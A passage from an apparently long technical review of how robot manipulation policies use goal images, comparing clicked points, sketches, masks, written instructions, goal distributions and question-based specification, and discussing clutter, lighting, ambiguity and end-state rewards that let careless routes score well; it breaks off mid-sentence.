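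The results only partly fit the hypothesis. With one block on the table there are no neighbours to bump, yet the goal-image policy was already 25 percentage points behind. If paying too much attention to neighbours were the main cause, that gap should grow as blocks are added, but it grew to 30 points with three blocks and then shrank to 20 with five. For pushing two blocks together, the gap did grow, from 10 points to 30. For separating blocks, it shrank from 35 points to 10 when a second cluster was added, as the clicked-point policy fell by 15 points and the goal-image policy rose by 10.

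The missing label could explain part of the constant disadvantage. The clicked-point policy always received a label for which of the three skills to use, whereas the goal-image policy had to infer the skill from the picture. It would have had to do this even with a perfectly staged goal image.

The samples are also small. If two policies both had a true success rate of 55%, ten attempts each would still produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Across all eight rows, clicked points succeeded in 75 of 110 attempts and goal images in 49 of 110, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. So clicked points were probably the better instruction on this robot, but it is unclear whether accidental shifts were the reason. Repeating the tests with goal images in which every neighbour is exactly in place, and again with neighbours moved on purpose, would show whether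 they were.

All the goal images came from the robot's own table and cameras, so the study barely covers most of the details listed above, such as lighting and camera position. Bui and colleagues mention hand-drawn sketches, which RT-Sketch uses, as another way to give a less detailed goal.

### Clutter hurts robots without goal images too

A robot that fails in a cluttered scene may fail because of the clutter rather than the goal image. Other objects can hide the target, look like it or block the arm, however the user specifies the task. Policies that receive written instructions show how large the effect of clutter is.

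*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested five such policies in a realistic simulator. It generated 6,000 scenes by adding one to twelve everyday objects to tasks such as picking up a can or putting a spoon on a towel. It excluded objects that would have made the instruction ambiguous and scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden.

| Policy | Success in the original scenes | Success with added clutter |
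|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% |
| π₀ | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% |

Some robots reached for the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of the spoon. Others collided with something or failed to grasp the target. The first five distractors caused most of the drop in performance, and adding more made little difference. In 216 scenes with a real arm, π₀ also did worse as the clutter increased, and a single distractor sometimes made it reach for the wrong object.

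Newer models have the same weakness. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six of them in simulation, all with success rates above 92% under normal conditions. Distractors lowered those rates by 26 to 32 percentage points. The models performed well when an object resembled the target but badly when a distractor stood where the target used to be, which suggests they had partly memorised where to reach.

Changes in lighting can do as much harm as clutter. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to turn on a lamp, dispense soap and fold shorts with a pair of robot hands, given written instructions. With their own image encoder, the average success rate was 81% in the original conditions. It fell to 51% with an extra bulb that cast shadows across the workspace, 43% with dimmer lights and 53% with two distractors. With an older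 encoder called MVP, the rate fell from 52% to 6%, 17% and 10% under the same three changes. There were 12 attempts per task in each condition.

Losses of 20 to 35 points are therefore normal for robots that never receive a goal image. Bui and colleagues' goal-image policy did no worse, losing 20 points when two blocks were added to the first and 30 when four were added. A loss counts against goal images only to the extent that it exceeds the loss with another kind of instruction in the same scene. Their clicked-point policy lost 15 points with three blocks and 35 with five, so the goal-image policy lost 5 points more with three blocks and 5 fewer with five. When the task was to push two blocks together, the goal-image policy lost 20 points more than the clicked-point policy in both crowded scenes.

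### Changing the goal image and leaving the scene alone

A cleaner experiment keeps the robot's surroundings familiar and changes only the goal image. Du and Song (*DynaGuide*, 2025) came close to this in CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured cubes. They trained a goal-conditioned policy by hindsight relabelling, using the last frame of each recorded attempt as the goal image for that attempt.

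When the test images also came from the ends of successful attempts, the policy operated the drawer, door, switch and button almost perfectly. Du and Song then made new goal images in which the part to be operated was in the desired position, but the arm and all the other objects were in random places. These images imitate the photograph a user would naturally take after opening the drawer and stepping back. With these images, the average success rate fell below 10%, with 50 attempts per task.

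That drop is far larger than the one clutter causes in policies with written instructions, and the goal images alone account for the difference. They seem to have been almost useless to the policy. A policy with no instructions performed the desired action by chance in roughly 8% of attempts, judging by the reported improvement over that policy.

Du and Song call these goals "underspecified", because the arm's pose no longer shows what the robot has just done. The goals are also over-specified, because each picture shows cubes and an arm in places that nobody asked for. Both problems could have contributed to the failure. At the end of a recorded attempt, the gripper is nearly always beside the thing it has just moved, so the policy may have learned to go where the gripper is in the picture and largely ignore the drawer. A goal image with the gripper in a random position would then send the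 robot to the wrong part of the desk.

An earlier test in the same paper shows another effect of fixed detail. The robot had to touch or move a cube of a certain colour, and the cubes started in random places. A goal image might show the blue cube on the left of the table when it was actually on the right, so touching the cube where it stood would not have matched the picture. The goal-conditioned policy did much worse with the cubes than with the fixed parts of the desk.

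Du and Song's own method was 5.4 times as successful as the goal-conditioned policy with the randomised pictures. It uses a policy that takes no goal, and a separate network h that predicts the code of the final scene if the robot takes action a from the current view o. The program then adjusts the action to raise

log Σ exp(−‖e(gᵢ) − h(e(o), a)‖ / σ),

where e is the image encoder, the sum runs over 20 goal images gᵢ, and σ sets how much the closest ones dominate. The drawer is open in all 20, while the cubes and the arm are somewhere different in each. Because the formula adds up the separate scores, a predicted scene can do well by coming near some of the images. Multiplying the scores would have required it to resemble all 20 at once, cubes included, and Du and Song found that this did not work.

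Few experiments of this kind exist, and DynaGuide's covers only clutter and the arm's pose, in simulation. Success rates are especially scarce for real robots working in different light from the goal photograph. *GIFT* (2026) shows picture sequences of a robot putting a bottle in a basket under unfamiliar lighting, but gives no success rates for them. Its goal images are also edited versions of other pictures. If the software edits the robot's current view, the goal image has the same light as the scene. So there is good evidence that irrelevant detail can make a goal-conditioned policy fail, but much less on how often an ordinary photograph from last week would cause this.

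### Training a policy to disregard appearance

DynaGuide's goal-conditioned policy was never trained on mismatched images, and more varied training can remove some of the weakness. Engineers often vary the colours and cropping of training images at random to make a policy less sensitive to them. With goal images, they usually apply the same change to the current view and the goal. *GHIL-Glue* (2024) points out that this is not enough and applies a separate random change to each.

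A policy can learn that an overall difference in brightness calls for no movement if the program changes the brightness of the current view and the goal image separately. For example, if the program brightens the current view by 20 levels and darkens the goal image by 10, the pair differs by 30 levels everywhere, but the recorded action is still the right one. The policy can learn from many such pairs to ignore the difference. Brightening both images by 20 levels would not teach this, because it adds no difference between them. Cropping the two images separately does something similar for small differences in camera position.

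GHIL-Glue uses the technique for subgoal images that software generates, because their colours, contrast and sharpness often differ from the camera's. It should help with an ordinary photograph for the same reason. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) finds that a generated image helps a policy when it shows the right object in the right place without spurious changes, even if it doesn't look perfect. But strong colour changes can teach a policy to disregard colour, and then it can't tell from the photograph whether to fetch the red mug or the orange one.

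World models can learn to ignore backgrounds too. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains an encoder to give similar codes to scenes that respond in the same way to the robot's actions, even if they look different. In a simulated maze, its success rate with new backgrounds ranged from 10.3% better to 2.6% worse than with the original background. One drastic background, which was not among the randomised training images, cut a comparison model's success rate by 22% but did not reduce JEPA-Bisim's. Coloured dots drifting through the maze did not reduce it either. On PushT, with only 1,000 training samples, a version of the method lost 11% under the more drastic backgrounds.

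*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) formalises the same idea by describing a goal in terms of how many steps the robot would need to reach it from every other state. If two photographs show the same arrangement in morning and evening light, their step counts are identical, so they get the same description. The paper proves that this description keeps everything the best possible policy needs and drops noise that has no effect on reaching the goal. In its experiments, which used a network's estimates of the step counts, goal-conditioned policies succeeded more often and generalised better.

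The theorem covers irrelevant details that the robot can't change, but not those it can. The robot can't move the sun, so the light doesn't affect the goal's description. It can move the newspaper, and doing so takes steps, so a goal with the newspaper on the counter gets a different description from one without it. The mug's handle and the vase's exact position also affect the description.

Training on cluttered scenes helps with distractors, at least for policies with written instructions. Rasouli and colleagues trained π₀ on another 45 demonstrations per skill with distractors on the table. Its success rate on the real arm rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of attempts with a collision fell from 38% to 27%. The instruction named the target, so the policy could learn that the other objects didn't matter.

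A goal image doesn't name the object the user cares about. An engineer could train a policy to leave newspapers alone by using examples in which the newspaper differs between the current image and the goal image but the recorded action doesn't touch it. But another user might photograph the same kitchen because they want the newspaper back on the counter, and their photograph would be identical to one from a user who doesn't care about the newspaper.

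## How can a user mark which parts of the picture matter?

A photograph alone can't show whether the user wants the newspaper back on the counter, so the goal function φ needs other information to keep the mug in the goal and ignore the newspaper. The proposals differ in how much of this information the user must supply, from nothing beyond the photograph to ten answers about a bowl of milk.

### Nothing beyond the photograph

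The least demanding approach for the user is to have the system guess that whatever differs between the current view and the goal image matters. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) builds a world model on this guess. An encoder turns the current view s and the goal image g into a single code, and a decoder learns to reconstruct only the difference, g − s. Another network predicts how the code will change after an action. Anything that looks the same in both images, such as wallpaper, cancels out, so the model doesn't have to represent it. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted code is close to the code for the goal image paired with itself, where the difference is zero.

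The case for this design rests on which prediction errors a planner can afford. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best plan and cᵢ the true cost of some other plan, and suppose that any plan within ε of the best is good enough. Nair and colleagues prove that the planner will choose a good enough plan if two conditions hold:

- its error about the best plan is less than ε
- its error about each plan that isn't good enough is less than (cᵢ − c₁) − ε.

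For example, if the cost is the distance in centimetres between the mug and its goal position, ε is 2 cm, and the best plan leaves the mug 1 cm away, then the model can be wrong by up to 2 cm about that plan and by up to 17 cm about a plan that leaves the mug 20 cm away. Accuracy therefore matters most for plans that nearly reach the goal, where g − s is small and easy to predict.

The model learned from 2,000 attempts in which a simulated arm moved at random, and hindsight relabelling supplied the goals. Its average error over 1,000 random action sequences was the largest of the models tested, but its error on the ten best sequences was by far the smallest. On three of four tasks with blocks and a door, planning with this model succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than planning with the alternatives.

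This discards what already matches, but the irrelevant details that cause trouble in last week's photograph don't match. The missing newspaper and the evening light are both differences, so they remain in g − s along with the mug. Nair and colleagues expected a similar problem with lights that change and distractors that move during an attempt, and thought a person would probably have to indicate what was relevant. The guess can also discard too much. In one test, the model didn't predict the movement of blocks that weren't part of the goal, so a planner using it might not predict that the arm will hit the vase.

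Training on a large and varied set of recordings can teach a policy to ignore some differences. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained HumanWAM-Goal on 45,900 hours of first-person video of people handling objects and 14,600 hours of robot data. The model takes a goal image and predicts future video and actions together. The researchers described both human and robot movements by the position and orientation of each wrist and how far the hand or gripper was open, estimating a person's hand opening from the gap between thumb and index finger. A hand closing on a mug and a gripper doing the same therefore gave the model similar training examples.

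After further training on robot data, the policies could follow goal images that showed a person's hands instead of the robot's gripper. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the arrangement of the objects guided the robot despite the difference in appearance. The result is encouraging, given how badly the goal-conditioned policy in the DynaGuide experiments performed with an arm in an unexpected pose, but it doesn't show that the policies are dependable. Before the further training, HumanWAM-Goal succeeded in 30.5% of attempts across 20 real tasks, up from 20.0% without the human video.

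Ignoring the difference between a hand and a gripper can itself cause errors. If the photograph shows a hand holding the mug above the shelf, the user may want the robot to hold it there, or may have taken the picture a moment too early. A policy that has learned to disregard hands has less information to distinguish these cases.

### A sentence about what should change

A short written instruction leaves out nearly everything that a photograph includes, but a robot has to learn how words relate to pictures. Myers, He and colleagues taught this with pairs of pictures because an instruction such as "move the pan to the left" describes a change, and a photograph of the pan in its final position doesn't show that it moved left.

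Their method, GRIF, which Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, describe, has one encoder, f, for the sentence ℓ and another, h, for the start image s₀ and goal image g together. Training raises the similarity

cos(f(ℓ), h(s₀, g))

when the sentence and the two images come from the same trajectory, and lowers it when they come from different ones. If all the mismatched pairs came from different kitchens, the encoders could succeed by recognising which objects were present. So half of each training batch comes from trajectories stored next to one another, many of which share a scene. To tell these apart, the encoders have to represent what happened to the objects.

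Only 7,000 of the trajectories had written labels, but another 47,000 without labels could still be used to train the policy by passing their start and goal images through h. At run time, the user gives a sentence, f turns it into a code similar to those h produces, and the policy acts on that code.

Myers and colleagues tested GRIF on 15 new instructions in three toy-kitchen scenes. It did significantly better than every alternative on eight instructions and about as well as the best alternative on the rest. A policy trained only on the labelled trajectories never succeeded. When they removed the start image, so that sentences had to match the goal image alone, the method failed almost completely. They also tested the encoders without the robot, by having them pick the right pair of images for a sentence from 256 candidates. With 3,000 labels, the right pair was among the top five 73% of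 the time, compared with 2% by chance.

GRIF's φ therefore keeps the changes that people mention, and its training does little to preserve the others. Nobody labelled a trajectory "the light dimmed slightly", so encoding the light doesn't help match sentences with images. Goals specified this way are less precise. In the tests, an instruction to move an object in some direction counted as done if the object had visibly moved that way, and an object placed relative to another only had to be in the right quadrant and roughly aligned. A user who wants the mug 5 cm from the vase needs a goal specification closer to an image.

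### Pictures from somewhere else

A goal picture of a different kitchen doesn't include the newspaper in this one, so the robot won't try to reproduce it. Cui and colleagues tested this idea with photographs from the internet. The user provides one picture of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave. The program then compares the change between the two pictures with the change in the robot's own view, subtracting codes as described earlier.

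The researchers counted how many of the 25 best-ranked frames from the simulated kitchen showed the finished task. These are the results with CLIP, the best of the three encoders:

| How the user gave the goal | Average over six tasks | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 62% and 100% |
| Internet pictures | 60.7% | 13% and 92% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 0% and 98% |
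| Written instruction | 9.8% | 0% and 46% |
| No goal, frames chosen at random | 11.4% | 5% and 33% |

Internet pictures worked well for opening the microwave (92%) but poorly for turning the burner knobs (13% and 18%). Written instructions did no better than chance on average, even though CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This fits with GRIF needing labelled robot data in addition to CLIP.

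The ranking was also useful for training. With similarity to internet pictures as the reward, a policy learned from imperfect recordings reached 91% of an expert's score, compared with 81% for plain imitation. Those tests used selected goal pictures with high similarity scores, so they indicate what a good pair of pictures can do. On real videos of people opening things, CLIP was only slightly better than guessing.

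This φ discards the particular scene, including details that the user may need. Cui and colleagues say that the method suits tasks where success changes how an object looks, but not tasks defined by position. A microwave door looks different when open, but a mug on the shelf looks much like a mug on the counter. Photographs of someone else's shelf also don't show where on this one the mug should go. The codes also change when the robot's arm blocks the view. The researchers suggest using software to find the arm's outline, cut the arm out of the image and fill in what is behind it.

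### A sketch of the finished scene

A user can show which parts of the scene matter by sketching the goal. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that takes a line drawing of the finished scene instead of a goal image. The user draws the edges of the table, the drawers and the objects that matter, and can leave out irrelevant objects such as a newspaper.

Nobody was going to draw a sketch for each of the roughly 80,000 trajectories in the training data, which people had recorded by steering a robot in virtual reality. The researchers therefore automated the drawing:

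1. They started with a network that could turn photographs into line drawings. It had learned from 1,000 internet pictures, each with five drawings by different people, and its training penalised only the distance to the nearest of the five, since a scene can be drawn properly in several ways.
2. One person traced the final frames of 500 robot trajectories with a stylus, leaving out the robot's arm, and the network continued its training on these.
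3. The network converted the final frame of every trajectory into a sketch, which became the goal for that trajectory. This is hindsight relabelling with a drawing in place of the camera frame.
4. The policy learned to imitate the recorded actions, given the sketch and the last six camera images.

The program coloured some of the goals, reduced others to detected edges and left others as photographs, so that the policy would accept goals with different amounts of detail.

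Sundaresan and colleagues compared it with two other policies trained on the same trajectories. One had the same design but took ordinary goal images, and the other was RT-1, an earlier Google policy that follows written instructions. Each skill or test had 15 set-ups. The first figure in each cell is the average distance, in pixels, between where the object ended up and where it should have been. The second is the share of attempts in which the robot retried excessively.

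| Test | Written instruction | Sketch | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.4, 0% | 3.5, 6% | 3.9, 33% |
| Take an object out of a drawer | 5.7, 0% | 4.8, 13% | 4.7, 20% |
| Open a drawer | 4.5, 0% | 3.3, 0% | 5.0, 7% |
| Close a drawer | 2.7, 0% | 3.0, 0% | 3.7, 7% |
| Knock an object over | 7.4, 0% | 5.4, 13% | 5.6, 40% |
| Stand an object upright | 7.8, 6% | 5.1, 0% | 4.2, 27% |
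| Move near, with 5 to 9 distractors | not tested | 4.8, 13% | 8.0, 67% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.0, 40% | 4.5, 13% | not tested |

In the six ordinary tests, the sketch and goal-image policies were about equally precise, but the goal-image policy retried excessively in 22% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the sketch policy. Retrying can undo the work or knock objects off the table. The researchers attribute the excessive retries to the policy trying to match the goal image exactly. Their explanation has better support than the similar hypothesis in the pushing study, because the two policies differed only in the kind of goal picture they learned from, and a robot trying to match an image exactly would be expected to keep correcting small mismatches.

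With distractors, the gap in precision became large too. The robot with the goal image often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. The researchers added the distractors after setting up the scene, so probably neither the goal image nor the sketch showed them. The sketch policy probably did better because it had trained on drawings that didn't show everything in view. People who watched the videos rated its results 1.63 times as high as the goal-image policy's for object position and 1.5 times as high for doing the right task.

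The results with ambiguous instructions need more caution, because only some of the 15 instructions were ambiguous, such as moving an apple near "the orange" when there were several oranges. Others, such as "move left apple near orange", were clear to a person, but RT-1 had never trained on such phrases. Its poor results on those reflect the limits of a policy from the early 2020s as much as the limits of language.

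The pixel distances also make all three policies look somewhat better than they were. An annotator measured each distance in the frame that best matched the goal, so an attempt that reached the right arrangement and then ruined it could still score well. When the task was to stand a can upright, both picture-based policies tended to put it in the right place but leave it on its side, which gave a small distance even though the task had failed.

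A sketch leaves out texture, shading and anything else the user doesn't draw, and it adds drawing errors. On the task of moving one object near another, the average error was 7.2 pixels when people drew freehand beside a reference picture and 3.5 when they traced over it. Users can easily trace the table and drawers from the robot's current view, but they still have to draw the mug where they want it to go. Drawings by six other people worked about as well as the original annotator's. The policy sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place. The researchers suspect this happened because the automatic drawings occasionally showed details that the real objects lacked.

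Cui and colleagues had found that drawings worked much worse than photographs (42% against 91%). The results probably differ mostly because their encoder had no training on robot sketches, whereas this policy had learned from tens of thousands.

### Masks

A user who has a photograph can mark the relevant part of it directly. A mask assigns each pixel i a weight mᵢ, which is 1 where the user has painted and 0 elsewhere. The distance then becomes

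d(x, g) = Σ mᵢ(xᵢ − gᵢ)².

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the mug covered 36 pixels and differed from the background by 80 brightness levels. Suppose it forms a square of 6 by 6 pixels and the user paints exactly those:

| Difference from the goal image | Error over the whole image | Error inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mug at all | 230,400 | 230,400 |
| Mug somewhere else | 460,800 | 230,400 |
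| Room 12 levels darker | 589,824 | 5,184 |
| Shadow 30 levels deep, covering the mug | 921,600 | 32,400 |
| View shifted sideways by one pixel | at least 819,200 | 38,400 |
| Robot's arm in view, but not in front of the mug | 2,560,000 | 0 |

A tolerance of 100,000 now rejects the two cases the user minds and accepts the four others. The newspaper has no effect at all.

The mask marks a place in the picture, though, not an object, so a tin of the same brightness in the same spot would also pass. Like the plain pixel distance, the masked distance gives the robot little guidance until the mug is nearly in place. The robot can knock the vase off the shelf without changing the error, as long as no part of the vase enters the masked area. If the user adds the vase to the mask, the vase has to stay exactly where it was in the photograph, and "beside the vase" becomes two fixed positions.

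Software can find the outline of whatever the user clicks on, so the user can click instead of painting. This makes the job roughly the same as clicking on points in the pushing study.

### Several examples of the finished scene

Instead of marking what matters, a user can show the robot several acceptable results and let a program work out what they share. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, describe a policy whose goal is a probability distribution over end states. The reward for a state is the logarithm of its probability, so the robot aims for states that would be typical of the examples. For a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the reward is

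r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

leaving out a constant. The mean μ is the average of the examples. The matrix Σ records how much each variable varies across them and which variables vary together.

Suppose the state has only two variables, the position m of the mug along the shelf and the position n of the newspaper along the counter, both in centimetres. The user provides four examples:

| Example | Mug, m | Newspaper, n |
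|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 19 | 80 |
| 4 | 21 | 80 |

The means are 20 and 50. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1 for the mug and 900 for the newspaper, and the two don't vary together. The reward is therefore

r = −½ [(m − 20)² + (n − 50)² / 900].

Putting the mug 3 cm from its average position gives a penalty of 4.5. The newspaper has to be 90 cm from its average position to give the same penalty. A single goal image would have weighted errors in the two objects' positions equally.

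The method also sets any entry of Σ⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 to zero. The newspaper's entry is 1/900, so it is set to zero, and the reward becomes −½(m − 20)². Nasiriany and colleagues point out that ignoring a variable is the same as making every value of it equally likely, so a mask is a special case of a goal distribution. However, which entries fall below the cut-off depends on the units. In metres, the newspaper's variance is 0.09 and its entry is about 11, so it would stay.

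A distribution can also express a relationship, which a mask can't. If the mug is always about 10 cm to the right of the vase, but the pair stands in different places along the shelf, Σ records that the two positions vary together. The reward then depends mainly on the gap between them, and the robot can put the mug beside the vase wherever the vase is.

The policy takes μ and Σ as inputs, so, unlike the success classifiers described earlier, it needs new examples but no retraining for a new task. Nasiriany and colleagues report that one policy trained this way learned faster than separate policies for each task and could do more than goal-conditioned policies.

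The main source of error is coincidence. If the user took all four photographs in the morning, the program has no evidence that the light may vary. Suppose the scene has 20 irrelevant details, each equally likely to be in either of two states in any photograph. The chance that a given detail is the same in all four is 1 in 8, so on average 2.5 of the 20 will look like requirements. With eight photographs, the average falls to about 0.16, but the user has to stage or find twice as many finished scenes.

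Fitting a single Gaussian can also average two good goals into a bad one. If the mug is 10 cm to the left of the vase in half the examples and 10 cm to the right in the other half, the mean is the spot where the vase stands. Nasiriany and colleagues also allow a mixture of four Gaussians, which can represent each side separately.

For camera images, they fit the Gaussian to compressed codes from a variational autoencoder, like those RIG used, and allow each number in the code its own variance. The program can then ignore the newspaper only if the encoder represents it in separate numbers. If one number depends on both the newspaper and the mug, the program can't ignore one without ignoring the other.

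### Asking which variations are allowed

The most direct method is to ask the user, as in the system proposed in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025). A person performs the task once in front of a 3D camera, and the program lists what changed. It then asks which of the changed objects matter, which of their properties matter and which values would be acceptable. The user can accept one value, a range or any value.

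In one example, it takes ten questions to establish what matters when someone pours milk into a bowl. The carton is now emptier, but the user leaves that change out because the carton was only a means to an end. The bowl may also have shifted when the carton touched it, and the user can mark that as irrelevant. The amount of milk does matter, and the user accepts anything from 0.28 to 0.32 litres. The user also says that any container for liquids could replace this particular bowl.

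Of all the remedies, this comes closest to having the user write down the acceptable set A. The program asks only about what changed during the demonstration. It discards whatever didn't change, and discards anything else only if the user agrees. Asking only about changes keeps the number of questions manageable, because that number grows with the product of the number of objects, the number of properties per object and the number of values needed to describe a range.

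The user can still answer carelessly. A glass vase would presumably count as a container for liquids, so a robot that poured 0.3 litres of milk into it would satisfy the stated goal. The system also relies on an existing catalogue of objects and their properties, so it couldn't ask about a newspaper that isn't in the catalogue. The objects need printed markers on them so that the camera can locate them.

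### Where relevance comes from

If a photograph contains 20 details that might or might not matter, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions of what the user wants. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve that number, so ten answers leave about a thousand. Users are unlikely to answer 20 questions to have a mug put away, so the information their answers don't supply has to come from data or from assumptions built into the system.

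The training data often reflects other people's judgements about what matters. In RT-Sketch, a single annotator decided what to trace in the 500 robot images, and the network applied those choices to 80,000 trajectories. GRIF learns which changes matter from the people who labelled its 7,000 trajectories. Goal-aware prediction has no such labels and assumes that differences matter, which is wrong for the newspaper. Even the program that asks questions depends on someone having decided beforehand which properties a bowl has.

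Borrowed judgements about what matters are likely to suit most users, since few people care where an old newspaper lies. They fail a user who photographed the kitchen because they wanted everything put back as it was. If φ ignores the newspaper, the measured distance to the goal is zero as soon as the mug is on the shelf, so the robot's measurements would not show that part of the task was unfinished.

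## What does a picture of the result leave out?

Masks remove unneeded detail from a goal image, but they can't add what the camera never recorded. A photograph of the tidy kitchen shows that a jar has its lid on, but not whether the lid is tight. It also doesn't show the weight of the kettle, the temperature of the pan, the shelves behind the cupboard door, or how the kitchen got into that condition.

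### Facts the camera doesn't record

Two states that look identical to the camera are the same distance from any goal image, so no encoder or tolerance can separate them. A single frame also doesn't show motion, so a vase standing firmly can look the same as one just starting to topple.

The goal image doesn't show whether the user wants the kettle full or which drawer the spoons should be in. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can register the kettle's weight, and a log can record which drawer the robot opened, but the program has nothing to compare this information with.

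Batra and colleagues suggest replacing the single image with a video of the finished scene, filmed from camera positions chosen to resolve such ambiguities. To show where the spoons go, for example, the user would open the drawer and film inside it. A video can show where things are but not how hot they are or whether a lid is loose, and the user has to guess in advance which doors to open and film behind. Their own description of a state has a similar gap, since it lists the position and orientation of every rigid part but not its mass, and they leave liquids for later work.

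### The locker experiment

In *FoAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the goal image can't identify the task. A robot has to put an object on a particular layer of a locker. The object then disappears from view, so the final picture looks the same whichever layer it is on.

A policy that receives only pictures cannot distinguish tasks that have the same first view and the same goal image. If there are k such tasks and no outcome satisfies more than one of them, the policy's success rates on them add up to at most 100%, so their average is at most 1/k. For two tasks, the limit is 50%, however well the policy has learned to use the arm.

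FoAM takes a written instruction as well as a goal image. It also has an extra training task, which Liu and colleagues call foresight. The network predicts a long run of actions and, for each future step, a compressed version of what the camera will show. Training compares the prediction for the end of the task with the goal image and minimises

L = L_action + 2 L_foresight + 10 L_reg.

L_action measures how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones, and L_foresight measures how far the predicted final view is from the goal image. L_reg keeps the distribution of a variable that represents the demonstrator's style close to a bell curve. When the robot is working, the program drops the foresight part and uses only the predicted actions.

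The researchers trained each policy on 50 demonstrations per task in simulation and gave it 50 attempts at each task:

| Simulated tasks | Picture only | Instruction only | Both | Both, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locker (8 tasks) | 23% | 32% | 51% | 85% |
| Blocks (40 tasks) | 39% | 71% | 81% | 91% |
| Two arms (12 tasks) | 45% | 33% | 36% | 86% |
| Blocks in new colours (4 tasks) | 45% | 0% | 11% | 66% |

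Some block tasks are ambiguous in the same way as the locker, because "pick the right yellow block" and "transfer the right yellow block" both end with the block out of view. On the block tasks, adding the instruction to the picture accounts for most of the improvement, from 39% to 81%. On the locker tasks, the instruction raised success from 23% to 51%, and foresight raised it another 34 points, to 85%. Foresight adds no information about which layer the user wants, so ambiguity can't explain the whole increase.

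Instructions also hurt performance when the blocks were in colours absent from training. The instruction-only policy never succeeded, and adding an instruction to the picture lowered success from 45% to 11%. Adding foresight more than reversed that drop.

In a test with a real two-layer locker, FoAM put a bitter melon on the requested layer in 14 of 20 attempts. The policy that used both the picture and the instruction but had no foresight succeeded 12 times, and the instruction-only policy 10 times. Liu and colleagues give no score for the picture-only policy because it couldn't reliably do the intended task.

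### Why the careless route can score better

An instruction can name the right shelf without specifying how the robot should get there. The only feature of a route that affects the sparse reward is its length, so a careful route and a careless one of equal length earn the same total reward.

If care takes time, the careless route earns more. Suppose the robot can shove its way past the vase and spend 40 steps short of the goal, or go around it and spend 60. With −1 per step and a discount of 0.98, the totals are

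careless: −(1 − 0.98⁴⁰) / 0.02 ≈ −27.7

careful: −(1 − 0.98⁶⁰) / 0.02 ≈ −35.1.

A robot that learns to maximise this reward will take the careless route, provided that the vase ends up looking as it did in the photograph. The same calculation applies to other process constraints, which are requirements on how the robot does the work:

- Moving slowly near glass takes more steps, so it lowers the total.
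- A grip of 50 newtons earns as much as one of 5 if the mug survives both.
- The user may want the robot to wipe the shelf before putting the mug on it. Wiping around the mug afterwards gives the same picture, with dust underneath.
- Coffee that drips onto the floor below the frame costs nothing.
- Touching the vase costs nothing either.

Planning with a world model has the same weakness when the planner compares only the predicted final view with the goal image. Policies trained by imitation have no reward to exploit, and they tend to handle objects as the people in their training data did. They may handle objects carefully if those people did, but the user's photograph does not specify this.

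### How often success hides careless work

Evaluations that check only the end state have the same limitation. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that in BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated household tasks, a robot can hit the furniture or damage the object it is handling and still get full credit. *SafeStage* (2026) calls such results "unsafe success". Its examples include carrying an item through a hazardous area and leaving the scene unstable.

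*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. It kept the success tests of existing simulated tasks and checked each recorded attempt against up to eight kinds of limit. These included 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object being moved, and 5 mm of movement for an object not involved in the task. A limit applied only where it made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

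Of 18 policies tested on tabletop tasks, 15 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, but 18% to 28% of their attempts broke at least one limit. On kitchen tasks, nine policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful attempts.

Many of these breaches may be minor. The researchers also scored each attempt's worst breach from 0 (no breach) to 1 (for most limits, twice the permitted value). The safest tabletop policy averaged 0.104 over all attempts and broke a limit in 18% of them, so its unsafe attempts averaged about 0.58. A breach of that size would be a force of about 316 newtons, which could break a glass vase, or a nudge of about 8 mm, which might go unnoticed.

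Policies can also move very differently while succeeding about equally often. *RoboEval* (2025) compared π₀.₅ with ACT, an imitation policy, on packing a box. π₀.₅ succeeded in 54% of attempts and ACT in 48%, a difference within the margin of error. But π₀.₅ moved along a path 2.7 times as long, with four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). *Shades of Success* (2026) notes that combining such measures into one score means choosing how to weight them. Someone has to decide, for instance, how many slips are as bad as one collision.

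The results in *SafeVLA-Bench* show that a test of the end state can miss a great deal of rough handling, and checking for a match with a goal image is such a test. The policies in the benchmark follow written instructions, so the results don't show that goal images make robots careless.

### A broken vase no longer matches the photograph

A good reply to this argument is that a full photograph discourages visible damage without anyone having to think of the vase beforehand. If the robot smashes the vase in view of the camera, the scene no longer matches a photograph that shows it intact. The robot can't repair the vase, so it receives −1 at every step from then on, for a total of −50. That is much worse than the −35.1 for the careful route.

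This protection is limited. A crack at the back of an object doesn't change the picture, and neither does damage to a plant outside the frame. If the robot spills water and wipes it up before the end, the final view still matches, even though the water may have run into a socket. Small damage can also fall within the tolerance. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a missing mug gave a squared error of 230,400 and an average change in lighting gave about 128,000. A chip covering 4 pixels that differ by 80 levels gives only 25,600.

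Risk is another problem. If the careless route breaks the vase with probability p, its expected total is

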